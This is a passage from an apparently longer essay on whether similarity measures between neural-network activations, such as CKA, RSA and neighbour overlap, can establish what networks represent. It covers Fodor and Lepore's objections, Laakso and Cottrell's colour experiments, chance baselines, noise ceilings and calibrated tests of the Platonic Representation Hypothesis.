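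The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that closeness only makes sense within a single space. To say that my concept of a dog is close to yours, we need to put both in the same space, so the dimensions of my space must mean the same as those of yours. Similarity of content between our concepts therefore presupposes sameness of content between the dimensions.

Fodor and Lepore (1999) show in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that closeness in a state space depends on which dimensions the space has. If a space of faces uses the weight of the face's owner instead of the width of the nose, closeness no longer predicts which faces look alike. Two people's spaces may also have different dimensions. Suppose you think that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your concept of Nebraska has a position on a dimension that my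 space lacks, and state-space semantics has no rule for how much this reduces the similarity between our concepts.

Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similar content could replace identical content. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is not true of a comatose Nixon. They argue that similar things are always similar in some respect, and that it can matter which respect.

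The same is true of second-order resemblance, because two systems can match in one relation and not in another. Isaac's *The Allegory of Isomorphism* (2019) gives the example of the whole numbers and the fractions, which can be paired one to one, but not in a way that preserves their order, because there is always another fraction between any two fractions.

Churchland replied in 1998 that we can compare two spaces that share no dimensions by comparing the shapes within them. He imagined two networks that recognise the faces of four families. In each network, the points for the four families' typical faces form the corners of a solid. If the two solids have the same shape, we can compare them even if the networks have different numbers of units and the solids are at different angles to the axes. He also cited experiments by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell as "a decisive answer" to Fodor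 and Lepore.

### Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. (They published a longer version in 2000.) The inputs were measurements of the light from each sample at different wavelengths, which they encoded in four ways to imitate species with different senses:

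- the "real" encoding used twelve numbers between 0 and 1
- the binary encoding wrote the same measurements as 96 zeros and ones
- the Gaussian encoding spread each measurement over five units
- the sequential encoding discarded the measurements and used only the sample's position in a list that was grouped by colour

They trained five networks on each encoding, each with three hidden units and different starting weights. They then calculated the Euclidean distance between the hidden-layer patterns for every pair of samples, and correlated the distances in each network with those in every other. Because they used a Pearson correlation without converting the distances to ranks, the test is closer to one of metric resemblance than of ordinal resemblance.

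A second experiment used only the real and sequential encodings and varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task.

| What they compared | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|
| Networks with the same encoding and different starting weights | above 0.87 |
| Networks with real, binary and Gaussian encodings | above 0.8 |
| Networks with the same encoding and 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.93 on average |
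| Networks with real and sequential encodings (second experiment) | about 0.3 |
| Hidden layers and their own inputs (second experiment) | 0.23 (real), 0.33 (sequential) |

The results answer one part of the 1992 objection. We can compare two activation spaces without matching their axes, and networks of different sizes can have very similar distances between activation patterns. The hidden layers also did more than copy the inputs, since their correlations with the inputs were low.

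The evidence about different senses is weaker. The real and Gaussian inputs correlated at nearly 1, and the binary inputs correlated at about 0.6 with both. Only the sequential encoding was very different, and networks that used it agreed least with the others. Laakso and Cottrell think this correlation of 0.3 was probably due to shorter training.

A high correlation could also reflect little more than the five categories. Suppose two networks each give all samples of a colour the same pattern, so each network has only five distinct points. In both, these points form two regular tetrahedra glued together at one face. Every two colours are 1 apart, except the two at the tips, which are 1.63 apart. The tips are red and blue in one network, and yellow and purple in the other. If there are equally many samples of each colour, about a fifth of all pairs of samples have the same colour and so a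 distance of zero in both networks. The correlation between the two networks' distances is 0.85 over all pairs of samples, but −0.11 over the ten pairs of different colours. The overall correlation is high because both networks group the samples by colour, even though they differ in which two colours are furthest apart.

Later work suggests that this matters for some tasks and not for others. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, extended the method to a wider range of networks and compared the relations between categories. Colour networks developed consistent relations that matched human judgements of colour. In networks that categorised faces, the relations could vary between networks and did not always reflect which faces people would call similar. Churchland's imaginary pair of face networks may therefore have been an optimistic example.

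### What the reply leaves open

Fodor and Lepore answered that Churchland had confused two kinds of space. They had asked about a space whose dimensions are properties such as the width of a nose, whereas the dimensions of an activation space are units and its positions are levels of activity. Showing that two systems have similar neural states does not show that they have similar thoughts, unless similar neural states always have similar content.

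Laakso and Cottrell don't argue that distances in state space capture content. They take this claim from state-space semantics and infer that two points represent the same thing if they have the same distances to other points. Their method therefore removes an objection to the theory, but it is not evidence that the theory is true.

Another of Fodor and Lepore's arguments is less successful. Suppose my space has dimensions for hardness, colour and weight, and yours has those three plus animacy. We agree about rocks on the three shared dimensions, but you think that rocks are more animate than turtles. Our concepts of a rock are then not very similar, although my space fits inside yours. This is a problem for anyone who compares only the shared dimensions, but Laakso and Cottrell compare distances in the whole of each space. If a rock and a brick are 1 apart on the shared dimensions and 6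 apart on animacy, they are √37, or about 6.1, apart in your space, and the correlation between our distances falls. Fodor and Lepore could still ask how far it can fall before our concepts stop being similar, and the method sets no threshold.

The method also requires matching each pattern in one network with a pattern in the other. Laakso and Cottrell do this by labelling each pattern with the input that caused it. This is reasonable for colour samples, because both networks receive the same ones, but it is harder for concepts such as justice, which no particular stimulus produces. So the comparison still requires a shared list of items, though it no longer requires the dimensions to have the same meaning.

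### Three readings of a middling score

The earlier Pearson correlation of 0.47 between Network 3 and the road is compatible with at least three views of what the network represents.

Network 3 represents the distances between the towns but gets some of them wrong. For example, it represents A and B as farther apart than they are.

**An accurate representation of something related.** Suppose the drive from A to B takes 40 minutes because the road crosses a mountain pass, while B to C takes 10 minutes and C to D takes 20. Network 3 places the towns at 0, 4, 5 and 7, so the distances between them are exactly proportional to the driving times.

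The positions might not represent anything. They might depend on how many trees are in the photograph of each town, and later layers might ignore them. They would then correlate with the road only because of where the trees happen to grow.

Resemblance alone cannot decide between these. If a layer represented whatever it resembled most, Network 3 would automatically represent driving times. It would also be almost impossible for any layer to represent something inaccurately, because an inaccurate representation of one thing would count as an accurate representation of something else.

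Collins (2009), in *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*, avoids this by explaining reference and description separately. The causal history of a state determines what it refers to, and something like isomorphism determines how the state describes it. A state can then be false, because it can refer to one thing while its structure fits another. If Network 3's positions come from road signs that give distances, 0.47 measures an error, but if they come from clocks, the researcher has compared an accurate representation with the wrong target.

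Causal history may not be enough to determine whether activations represent distances or driving times, since distances help to cause driving times and a network's data could reflect both. It also matters whether later layers use the activations' positions, as Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) accept for brain activity.

### Closer to one target than to its rivals

"Network 3 resembles driving times more than distances" is easier to support than "Network 3 resembles driving times enough to represent them". The second claim needs a threshold, which depends on the noise in the activations, the number of items and the score that unrelated systems would get. The first compares two scores computed from the same activations, items and formulas, so many of these factors affect both. If noise lowered the correlations with driving times and distances from 1 and 0.47 to 0.8 and 0.4, the correlation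 with driving times would still be higher.

Comparing scores for distance and travel time is informative only if the chosen places distinguish the two. On a road where everyone drives at a constant speed, times are proportional to distances, so the two targets get identical scores however many towns the researcher adds. She needs some places, like the mountain pass, where a short distance takes a long time to drive. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers who use RSA to compare complex systems that process high-dimensional stimuli may draw incorrect inferences about mechanism, which could explain contradictory findings about whether artificial networks resemble the primate visual system. Natural photographs differ in many ways at once, so the distances between activations could be similar in two systems that respond to different features.

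Which target scores higher also depends on the comparator, as it did with the road model and the county model. Even the best candidate may be wrong, because the layer might represent something nobody thought to test, such as the cost of petrol. A comparative result therefore supports the conditional claim that if the layer represents one of the tested targets, it probably represents the one with the higher score.

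### Perfect scores and symmetric targets

Even a perfect resemblance score can leave open what a network's activations represent. Suppose a network arranges six hues evenly around a circle in the right order, but labels red "yellow", yellow "green", and so on around the circle. Its dissimilarity matrix is identical to that of a network that labels every hue correctly, because moving every hue one step around the circle leaves all the distances the same. Both networks therefore match the hue circle perfectly, whether the comparison is metric, ordinal or topological.

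There are 720 ways to assign six hues to six points. If the points are evenly spaced, 12 of these give a perfect match, because we can rotate the circle to any of six positions and reflect it in each. The relations rule out the other 708 assignments but give no basis for choosing among these 12.

The four towns are a less symmetric target. The distances between them are all different, so only one of the 24 possible assignments of towns to points gives a perfect metric or ordinal match. Two assignments give a perfect topological match, because the sequence D, C, B, A has the same connections as A, B, C, D. Lower grades can therefore leave more interpretations open, though all three grades leave the same 12 open for the evenly spaced hues.

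Uneven spacing would remove the symmetry of the hue circle too. If red and yellow were further apart than any other neighbouring hues, rotating the circle would put the widest gap between the wrong pair of hues. But if the gaps differed only slightly, noise in the activations could easily hide the difference.

Calvo Garzon (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, argues that Laakso and Cottrell's kind of similarity allows more than one translation between two networks. He takes this to support W. V. Quine's thesis that there is no fact about what a speaker's words refer to, because incompatible translations can fit all the evidence. In the simplest case, the target is symmetric, so several translations fit the distances equally well. But this supports Quine's thesis only if the distances are the only evidence, and anyone can also test a network that calls red "yellow"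 by showing it a red card.

### Identifying digits by their relations

*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, 2025) measures how much relations alone reveal about what is represented. It defines ambiguity as the uncertainty about what something represents given the representation, *H*(*I*|*R*). A unit that could stand for any of ten digits with equal probability has an ambiguity of log₂10, or about 3.3 bits, while a unit with only one possible interpretation has zero ambiguity.

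Lässig trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, with one output unit for each of the ten digits, and asked whether someone could tell which unit stood for which digit if the units were in random order. Lässig calculated the cosine similarity between the incoming weights of every pair of output units, which gives a ten-by-ten table, then averaged the tables from five networks whose units had known labels to make a reference table. For each of ten test networks, a program tried all 3,628,800 orders of the units and chose the one whose table was closest to the reference.

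| Training | Output units identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Dropout (randomly switching off 20% of the hidden units during training) | 100% |
| Standard | 38% |
| None | 12% |

Networks trained with and without dropout recognised digits almost equally well, but only the dropout networks had relations distinctive enough to identify every unit. Guessing would identify 10% of them. In one standard network, trained without dropout, Lässig found that the correct order of units fitted the reference only slightly better than many wrong orders. Lässig calculates that the relations in the standard networks remove at least 12% of the ambiguity about which digit a unit represents, leaving up to 2.9 of the 3.3 bits.

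When Lässig compared only two output units at a time from the dropout networks, the method did no better than chance, because two units have a single similarity, which stays the same if they swap places. Accuracy relative to chance increased steadily as more units were added. The result for input units is harder to interpret. A separate decoder predicted how far each unit's pixel was from the centre of the image, with an *R*² of 0.84 for standard networks and 0.70 for dropout networks. Rotating or mirroring the image doesn't change that distance, so this doesn't show that relations could distinguish the top of the image from the bottom.

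The study is therefore good evidence that relations can be distinctive enough to identify content, but weaker evidence that they *determine* it. The tables compare weights, not activations, and the identification relied on five networks whose labels Lässig already knew and on the assumption that the units stood for digits. Lässig replies that a decoder could learn to infer such background facts, since one could tell from the relations 99.8% of the time whether a dropout network had trained on digits or on pictures of clothing, though this was a choice between only two datasets.

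The standard networks are also a problem for the stronger claim that relations determine content. If that were true, their output units would have much less definite content than those of the dropout networks. Yet in both kinds of network, the unit for seven responds to sevens and causes the answer "seven". It seems more natural to say that this role makes the unit represent seven, and that its relations to the other units are evidence, of varying quality, about what it represents.

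### Whether similarity measures can fix content

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that different AI models are converging on similar representations because they are learning the structure of one reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that the measures behind this claim provide no criterion for what any of the representations are about.

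Landau and Keren start from a problem Fodor raised for the view that a state represents whatever causes it. A brain state that occurs when somebody sees a dog also correlates with the light the dog reflects and with the image on the retina. If horses in poor light sometimes cause it too, the view cannot explain why it means "dog", applied wrongly to a few horses, and not "dog or badly lit horse", applied correctly every time. They argue that similarity measures have the same problem because they only show that two systems organise the same inputs in similar ways. Two vision models that both mistake badly lit horses for dogs would get a high score, but the score would not show whether either was making a mistake. The evidence for convergence is therefore compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

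Fodor's problem remains even if a rich enough set of relations leaves only one interpretation, as a defender could argue from results like Lässig's. If the target is the real distinction between dogs and horses, the models' distances are slightly wrong, because they put some horses among the dogs. If we redraw the dog category to include badly lit horses, the match improves. Choosing the interpretation with the best match therefore favours the one on which the models never make mistakes.

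A better reply is that similarity measures don't need to fix content by themselves. On O'Brien's and Collins's accounts, something else determines which things the states are about, and resemblance determines what they represent about those things. Landau and Keren's criticism doesn't apply to this use of the measures, which is compatible with their own proposal to look at what a state does for the system and how later processing uses it.

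Some theories say that functions come from evolution, which raises the question of whether AI models can have functions of the right kind. On Shea's account, learning can also provide them, so training may be enough. If training penalised the two vision models for labelling horses as dogs, that is a reason, independent of the score, to think that their shared state means "dog". The small mismatch with the real categories then measures how often the models are wrong.

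This reply is harder to apply to the convergence that Huh and colleagues describe, because they compare models with quite different tasks, such as predicting text and classifying images. The same structure could have a different target in each model, as with the text models that name the capital of Poland.

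## How high a score must be

A similarity score above a fixed threshold, such as 0.8, is not always good evidence that a layer resembles its target. Two layers with nothing in common can have a linear CKA of 0.8 if they are wide and the researcher uses few inputs, while a perfect model of a brain region may score only 0.3 if the recordings are noisy. To interpret a score, a researcher has to know what other systems would score on the same test.

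### What unrelated layers score

Suppose two layers have *d* units each, and all their activations for *n* inputs are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squared entries of *Y*ᵀ*X*, which has *d*² entries, one for each pairing of a unit in one layer with a unit in the other. Each entry is a sum of *n* products. The products have mean 0 and variance 1, so the square of their sum is about *n* on average. The numerator is therefore about *nd*².

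The two factors in the denominator are about the same size, so we can use ‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖²<sub>F</sub> for their product. On the diagonal of *X*ᵀ*X*, each of the *d* entries is a sum of *n* squares, so it is about *n* and its square is about *n*². The remaining entries, roughly *d*² of them, compare different units and have squares of about *n*. The total is about *n*²*d* + *nd*², so

CKA ≈ *nd*² / (*n*²*d* + *nd*²) = (*d*/*n*) / (1 + *d*/*n*).

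This is the null baseline of linear CKA for random activations.

| Units in each layer | Baseline with 1,024 inputs | Baseline with 10,240 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call this effect the width confounder, because models look more alike merely by being wider. In a wide layer, random patterns all have nearly the same length and are nearly at right angles to each other, so each input has a large inner product with itself and a small one with every other input. Both layers' tables of inner products therefore have large diagonals, which CKA counts as agreement. An "unbiased" version of CKA sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts the formula to match, so that unrelated layers score about zero on average.

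In real layers, a few directions usually contain most of the variance. The same derivation then gives a baseline of *D*/(*n* + *D*) for two layers with the same *D*, where *D* = (Σλ)²/Σλ² is roughly the number of directions with substantial variance and the λs are the variances along the principal directions. A layer with 4,096 units but a *D* of 50 would have a baseline of only about 0.05 with 1,024 inputs, so the baseline can't be calculated from the layer's width alone.

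Neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline. If two networks are unrelated, an item's *k* nearest neighbours in the second are a random choice from the other *n* − 1 items, so their expected overlap with its neighbours in the first is *k*/(*n* − 1). With *k* = 10 and 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.01, however wide the layers are. With four towns and *k* = 1, it is 0.33, which makes Network 3's overlap of 0.75 less impressive.

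The Pearson and Spearman correlations in RSA have a baseline of zero, because they average zero over all possible shuffles of the item labels. But with few items, individual shuffles often score highly. Of the 24 ways to label Network 3's four points, seven have a Pearson correlation with the road of at least 0.47, the score of the correct labelling, so 0.47 is hardly evidence of any relation to the road. Even a perfect match would occur by chance in one labelling out of 24, or 4% of the time.

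### Calibrating a score

The formulas for CKA assume a lot about the activations. Gröger and colleagues instead estimate the chance score from the activations themselves, with a procedure that works for any similarity measure:

1. Compute the score *s* with the two networks' patterns correctly paired by input.
2. Put one network's patterns in a random order, so that the pairing is meaningless, and compute the score again. Repeat this *K* times, usually between 200 and 500.
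3. Sort the shuffled scores together with the real one, and take the value at position 0.95(*K* + 1), rounded up, as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
4. Calculate (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), and replace any negative result with zero.

Suppose two wide layers have a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.52. Their calibrated score is 0.08/0.48, or 0.17. If two narrower layers have a CKA of 0.45 and a threshold of 0.10, their calibrated score is 0.35/0.90, or 0.39. The narrower layers are much further above chance, even though their raw score is lower.

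The last step rescales the score as well as subtracting τ, because width also inflates the CKA of layers that really are similar. Suppose two layers share a signal that would give them a CKA of 0.25 with unlimited inputs. By the same reasoning as before, their expected score is about (0.25 + *d*/*n*) / (1 + *d*/*n*). This is 0.63 if there are as many units as inputs, where the chance score is 0.5, and 0.85 if there are four times as many units as inputs, where the chance score is 0.8. If τ were exactly the chance score, the formula would return 0.25 both times. In practice τ is slightly above the average chance score, so the calibrated score is slightly too low.

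The shuffled scores also give a *p*-value, the share of the sorted list that is at least as high as the real score. Unlike the calibrated score, the *p*-value stays the same if we replace a measure with its square or any other increasing function of it. A calibrated CKA of 0.3 and a calibrated neighbour overlap of 0.3 are therefore not equal amounts of similarity, though both are above chance.

Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model give 768 pairs. If the pairs' chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about three standard deviations above the average. The real effect is smaller because layers in the same model resemble each other, but it still grows with the number of pairs. This makes deep models look more alike than shallow ones.

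Even if each pair is calibrated separately, about 38 of the 768 pairs would pass a 5% threshold by chance. Gröger and colleagues instead apply each shuffle to all the layers of one model at once, record the highest score over all the pairs, and calculate τ from these highest scores. After this correction, much of the evidence from CKA that large models converge disappears, but the evidence from neighbour overlap remains.

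**Groups of inputs.** The procedure assumes that the samples are exchangeable, meaning that if the networks were unrelated, every pairing of their patterns would be equally likely. Inputs that come in groups, such as frames from a few videos, violate this assumption, so Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that preserve the groups.

The two imaginary colour networks from the discussion of Laakso and Cottrell show the difference. Their distances had a correlation of 0.85 because each network gave all samples of a colour the same pattern. Shuffling all the samples breaks up the colours, so 0.85 would easily exceed the threshold. If the researcher shuffles samples only within each colour, every shuffle also scores 0.85, so the calibrated score is zero. That is the right result if she is testing for similarity finer than the five colour categories.

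### What a perfect model would score

A low score can be close to the best possible one. Brain recordings contain noise that no model can predict, so even a correct model correlates imperfectly with each participant's dissimilarity matrix. Neuroscientists therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the highest score a model could achieve given that noise.

*Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* describes the usual way to calculate the noise ceiling. For the lower bound, researchers correlate each participant's matrix with the average matrix of the other participants. For the upper bound, they correlate it with the average matrix of all participants, including that one. They then average each set of correlations over the participants.

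Suppose ten people have the same true dissimilarities, and noise adds as much variance to each person's matrix as the true dissimilarities do. A model that predicts the true dissimilarities exactly would have a correlation of 0.71 with each person. The lower bound of the noise ceiling is 0.67, because the average of the nine other people still contains some noise. The upper bound is 0.74, because the average of all ten contains some of each person's own noise. A score of 0.70 would leave almost nothing to explain in this study, but quite a lot in a study with a ceiling of 0.95.

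Dividing each score by the ceiling can mislead when the ceiling is low. If the ceiling is 0.08 and the model scores 0.06, the result is 0.75, which suggests a strong match even though the data could hardly show one. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* plots the ceiling beside the scores instead of correcting them. *Abstract rule generalization for composing novel meaning recruits a frontoparietal control network* likewise uses the ceiling as a descriptive benchmark and not for statistical inference.

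The calculation also treats all disagreement between participants as noise. If some of it reflects real differences between them, as it may have in Victor and colleagues' brightness experiment, a model of the average person could reach the ceiling while misdescribing every participant.

Artificial networks usually have no recording noise to limit the score. The nearest equivalent to comparing participants is comparing copies of a network that started from different random weights. Laakso and Cottrell's copies had correlations above 0.87 with each other, so a model that scored 0.85 against one of them would be nearly as close to it as the other copies were. Thobani and colleagues use the same kind of benchmark in their search for the transformations that relate members of a population.

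Two models can both reach the ceiling if the items in the experiment cannot distinguish them, so reaching it does not show that a model is right.

### What systems without the content score

Suppose 90% of the networks that represent distances along a road score above 0.6 when compared with the road. A researcher can infer little from this alone about whether a network that scores 0.7 represents the distances, because she also needs to know how often networks that don't represent them score above 0.6. If 60% of those networks do, and she started with even odds, she should be only 60% confident that the network represents the distances, but if 5% do, she should be about 95% confident.

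Random networks can set a higher baseline than random numbers. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, compared the first layers of image classifiers on twenty small photographs. They made two "random" networks by adding large amounts of noise to every weight of a trained one. The CKA between these two was 0.99, but it was only 0.95 between the original network and a copy trained further on similar photographs, although the second pair had far more in common.

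Photographs with similar pixels produce similar activations in almost any first layer. Two random networks therefore each resemble the photographs, and so resemble each other. Shuffling the photographs would not reveal that this resemblance arose without training, because it is real and far above chance.

Cui and colleagues remove the effect by finding the multiple of the pixel similarities that best fits each network's table of similarities, subtracting it, and comparing what is left. The random pair then scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. In a larger test, they checked how many of 50 pairs of trained networks scored significantly higher than random ones. At the fourth of eight blocks of layers, either none or 28% of the pairs did so with ordinary CKA, depending on how they made the random networks, and all of them did with the corrected version. In the last four blocks, no more than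 4% did with either version.

A researcher who claims that a network has *learned* the layout of a road should subtract the pixel similarities, because structure already present in the photographs should not count as learned. For the weaker claim that a layer represents the road, subtracting them may remove the structure the layer uses to represent it. In both cases, the researcher should report the scores of the raw photographs and an untrained network against the same target. These baselines matter even more for topological resemblance, because an untrained layer often matches perfectly.

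*Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2024) argues from simulations that two systems can easily get high RSA scores while classifying objects by different features. Suppose one trained network responds to shape and another to texture, and the test photographs show dogs and cars. The dogs all have legs and fur, and the cars all have wheels and shiny surfaces, so both networks group the dogs together and the cars together, and their dissimilarity matrices agree. A photograph of a car covered in fur would distinguish the networks. Dujmović and colleagues therefore recommend RSA studies that manipulate the images in ways motivated by theory.

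### Testing the measures

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, evaluated similarity measures for sensitivity and specificity, as one would a diagnostic test. A good measure responds to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignores changes that don't (specificity). They mainly studied BERT, an older language model, and compared linear CKA, Procrustes and a version of CCA that weights some correlations more than others.

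To test specificity, they compared BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. The weighted CCA failed because it gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two models than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA distinguished the layers better.

To test sensitivity, they deleted a layer's principal components one by one, starting with those of least variance, and measured the distance to the original layer after each deletion. They counted a change as detectable once this distance exceeded that between two models with different starting weights. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input, to tell whether sentences were positive or negative. With the layer intact, the probe was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

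| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

By this standard, a layer can lose more than half of its usable information about sentiment, measured as accuracy above chance, while its CKA score with the original layer stays as high as that of another copy of the model. This is expected, because CKA weights components by variance and the deleted components had little variance.

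Ding and colleagues then tested whether distances between layers predicted differences in performance across several benchmarks. Averaged over the language benchmarks, the rank correlations were 0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for the weighted CCA, so the three were closer than the table suggests. In one benchmark, a hundred copies of BERT trained with different seeds had similar accuracy on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on unusual ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures partly predicted these differences from activations for ordinary sentences. A measure that ignores all disagreement between seeds would therefore miss some that is meaningful. In the hardest benchmarks, though, no measure had an average correlation above 0.25.

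Klabunde, Wald and colleagues extended this approach in *ReSi* (2024) to 24 measures and six tests, on networks that process images, text or graphs. In the test closest to a claim about content, they added artificial clues to the correct label to the training data. The clue was always right for some groups of networks, and only sometimes right or random for others. A good measure should rate networks as more similar if they learned to rely on the clue to the same extent.

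CKA, RSA and Procrustes all separated the groups perfectly (1.00) in one set of image classifiers. In one set of BERT models, CKA scored 0.38 and RSA 0.47, and the best measures, which all compare neighbourhoods, reached only 0.64. A high CKA between two such language models is therefore poor evidence that they rely on the same clue, although the same CKA between two image classifiers might be good evidence.

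Across all six tests, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The best measure for images, which few researchers use, divides the number of neighbours an item has in both networks by the number it has in either. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues conclude that researchers need to choose a measure to suit the task. They tested only the last hidden layer of classifiers, and they acknowledge that networks with the same behaviour might still work differently inside.

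*Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) argues that this kind of choice has no principled basis when researchers compare networks with brains, because different similarity measures pick out different mechanisms and nothing determines which of them is relevant to recognising objects. Tests with known answers weaken this objection, because they can show that a measure misses a difference that matters. But they cannot settle it, because researchers still have to decide which differences matter and can seldom build two brains that differ in only one respect.

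### Optimising a score directly

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, tested how much a high score can leave out by constructing data that scored highly. They started with a table of random numbers the same size as a recording from a monkey's brain. They then adjusted the numbers in small steps that each raised the similarity score, until it was close to its maximum. Along the way, they trained decoders on the artificial data to recover facts about the monkey's task, such as whether it had to attend to the colour or the motion of some dots.

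They repeated this for five recordings and six measures, and recorded the score at which the decoders' accuracy had risen 90% of the way from chance to its level on the real recording. For one recording, this score ranged from less than 0.5 to almost 1 depending on the measure, as expected for measures with different scales. The score also varied between recordings for the same measure. A Procrustes score of 0.5 was enough for one recording, but another in which the monkeys did a similar task required more than 0.8.

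In the second of these recordings, the artificial data never became as informative as the real data under CKA or ordinary linear regression, even with scores near 1. This is again because, as the scores rose, the artificial data first captured the direction in which the recorded activity varied most. Under CKA, they captured the directions with less variance only near the end.

For example, suppose 90% of a layer's variance is along one direction, which represents a town's position, and 10% is along another, which represents whether the road to it is open. A second layer has only the first direction. The CKA between the layers is 0.99, but a decoder on the second layer could not do better than chance at telling whether the road is open. The Procrustes similarity is 0.95, or 0.80 on the angular scale that Cloos and colleagues use.

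This is consistent with Yamins and Nayebi's bound on the variance that a scaled rotation can leave unexplained. In the example, the bound is 14%, and the missing direction accounts for only 10% of the variance. A linear map can fit nearly all the variance and still miss the part that a task depends on.

Cloos and colleagues' artificial data don't come from systems performing a task, so their results show that data can score high without the relevant information, but not how often real networks do. But when they compared networks trained on the monkeys' task with two of the recordings, the measures disagreed about which networks were closest, and even about whether most of the networks beat simple baselines.

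### Altering the relation

Decoders and probes show that information is present, but a network might not use it. Klabunde and colleagues note that two models with similar outputs can have dissimilar representations, so matching behaviour is not enough either. If content depends on which relations a system uses, the researcher has to alter the relevant relation and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

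The alteration an experimenter needs depends on whether the resemblance is metric, ordinal or topological. Suppose a network places the four towns at 0, 1, 3 and 7 along one direction, in units of ten kilometres, and answers questions about them. The experimenter can move the activation pattern for town D while keeping all the weights fixed.

| New position of D | What changes | Prediction if the network uses the altered relation |
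|---|---|---|
| 8 | The ratios of distances, but not their order | It says that D is 50 kilometres from C instead of 40 |
| 5.5 | The order of two distances, but not the sequence of towns | It says that C is closer to D than to A |
| 0.5 | The sequence of towns | It says that the road from A to B passes through D |

If the first change has no effect on any answer and the second does, the network uses the order of the distances but not their sizes. Its activations may still match the road perfectly at the metric grade, but that match contributes nothing to what the network can do, so a metric claim about its content would be too strong.

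Most large disturbances make a network worse, so wrong answers about D could mean that she has just damaged it. A change in behaviour is evidence only if the answers change in the predicted direction and by roughly the predicted amount, while answers to questions that don't involve D stay the same. A disturbance of the same size in a random direction should also have a much smaller effect. Chen and colleagues' experiment with latitude and longitude was a weak test by this standard, because pushing cities away from their true coordinates hurt performance much more than pushing them closer helped.

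We can also use interventions to decide between rival targets. If Network 3's activations match driving times, moving D should change the network's answers about how long a journey takes. If its answers about kilometres change instead, the network is using its activations as distances, and their poor match with the road is an error.

### What each claim requires

The table lists what a researcher would need for each kind of claim. The scores and baselines should use the same inputs, dissimilarity measure and layers. If the researcher picks the best layer or scale, each shuffle should repeat that selection.

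| Claim | Suitable measure | Scores to compare it with | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric grade: the distances match up to one factor | Unbiased or calibrated linear CKA, together with Procrustes | Shuffled pairings; the raw inputs; an untrained network; copies with different seeds | A plot of one set of distances against the other that is a straight line through zero; changing a distance without changing the order changes the network's quantitative answers |
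| Ordinal grade: the order of the distances matches | Kendall's tau-a over all pairs of items | Shuffled labels, within categories if there are any; a model that predicts only the categories; the noise ceiling | Reversing the order of two distances reverses the network's comparisons |
| Neighbourhood structure: the same items are near each other | Neighbour overlap at a stated *k* | *k*/(*n* − 1); the overlap between the inputs and the target | Similar results for several values of *k*; moving an item next to new neighbours makes the network treat it like them |
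| Topological grade: the same connections and holes | Persistent homology, with a check of which item is where | Barcodes from shuffled data; the topology of the inputs | Enough items to fill the shape; breaking a connection, such as the one between December and January, changes the answers that depend on it |
| Content: the activations are about this target | The measure for the relevant grade, tested on networks whose content is known | The same score for rival targets and for networks that lack the content | Items that separate the rivals; later layers that use the relation; a causal history or function that links the activations to the target |

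## Which grade trained networks share

Researchers rarely know in advance what a real network represents, so many compare networks with each other instead. Most recent work of this kind tests the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. This is the 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues that AI models converge as they become more capable, even when one learns from images and another from text, because they are all learning the structure of one reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

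In the main experiment, each vision model processed 1,024 images from Wikipedia and each language model processed their captions. For each pair of models, Huh and colleagues compared the activations in every layer of one with those in every layer of the other and kept the highest similarity score. Language models that predicted text better had higher scores with the vision models. This trend appeared in measures that use all the distances between items, such as CKA, and in measures that use only each item's nearest neighbours.

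### Neighbours and distances after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with twelve language models and seventeen vision models, for 204 pairs. The layers had between 0.2 and 8 times as many units as there were inputs. Random activations with eight times as many units as inputs would have a CKA of 0.89, so the researchers calibrated every score against shuffled pairings. They then correlated the scores with the language models' ranking by capability.

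| Measure | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

According to the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's student, networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods but not on a shared global geometry.

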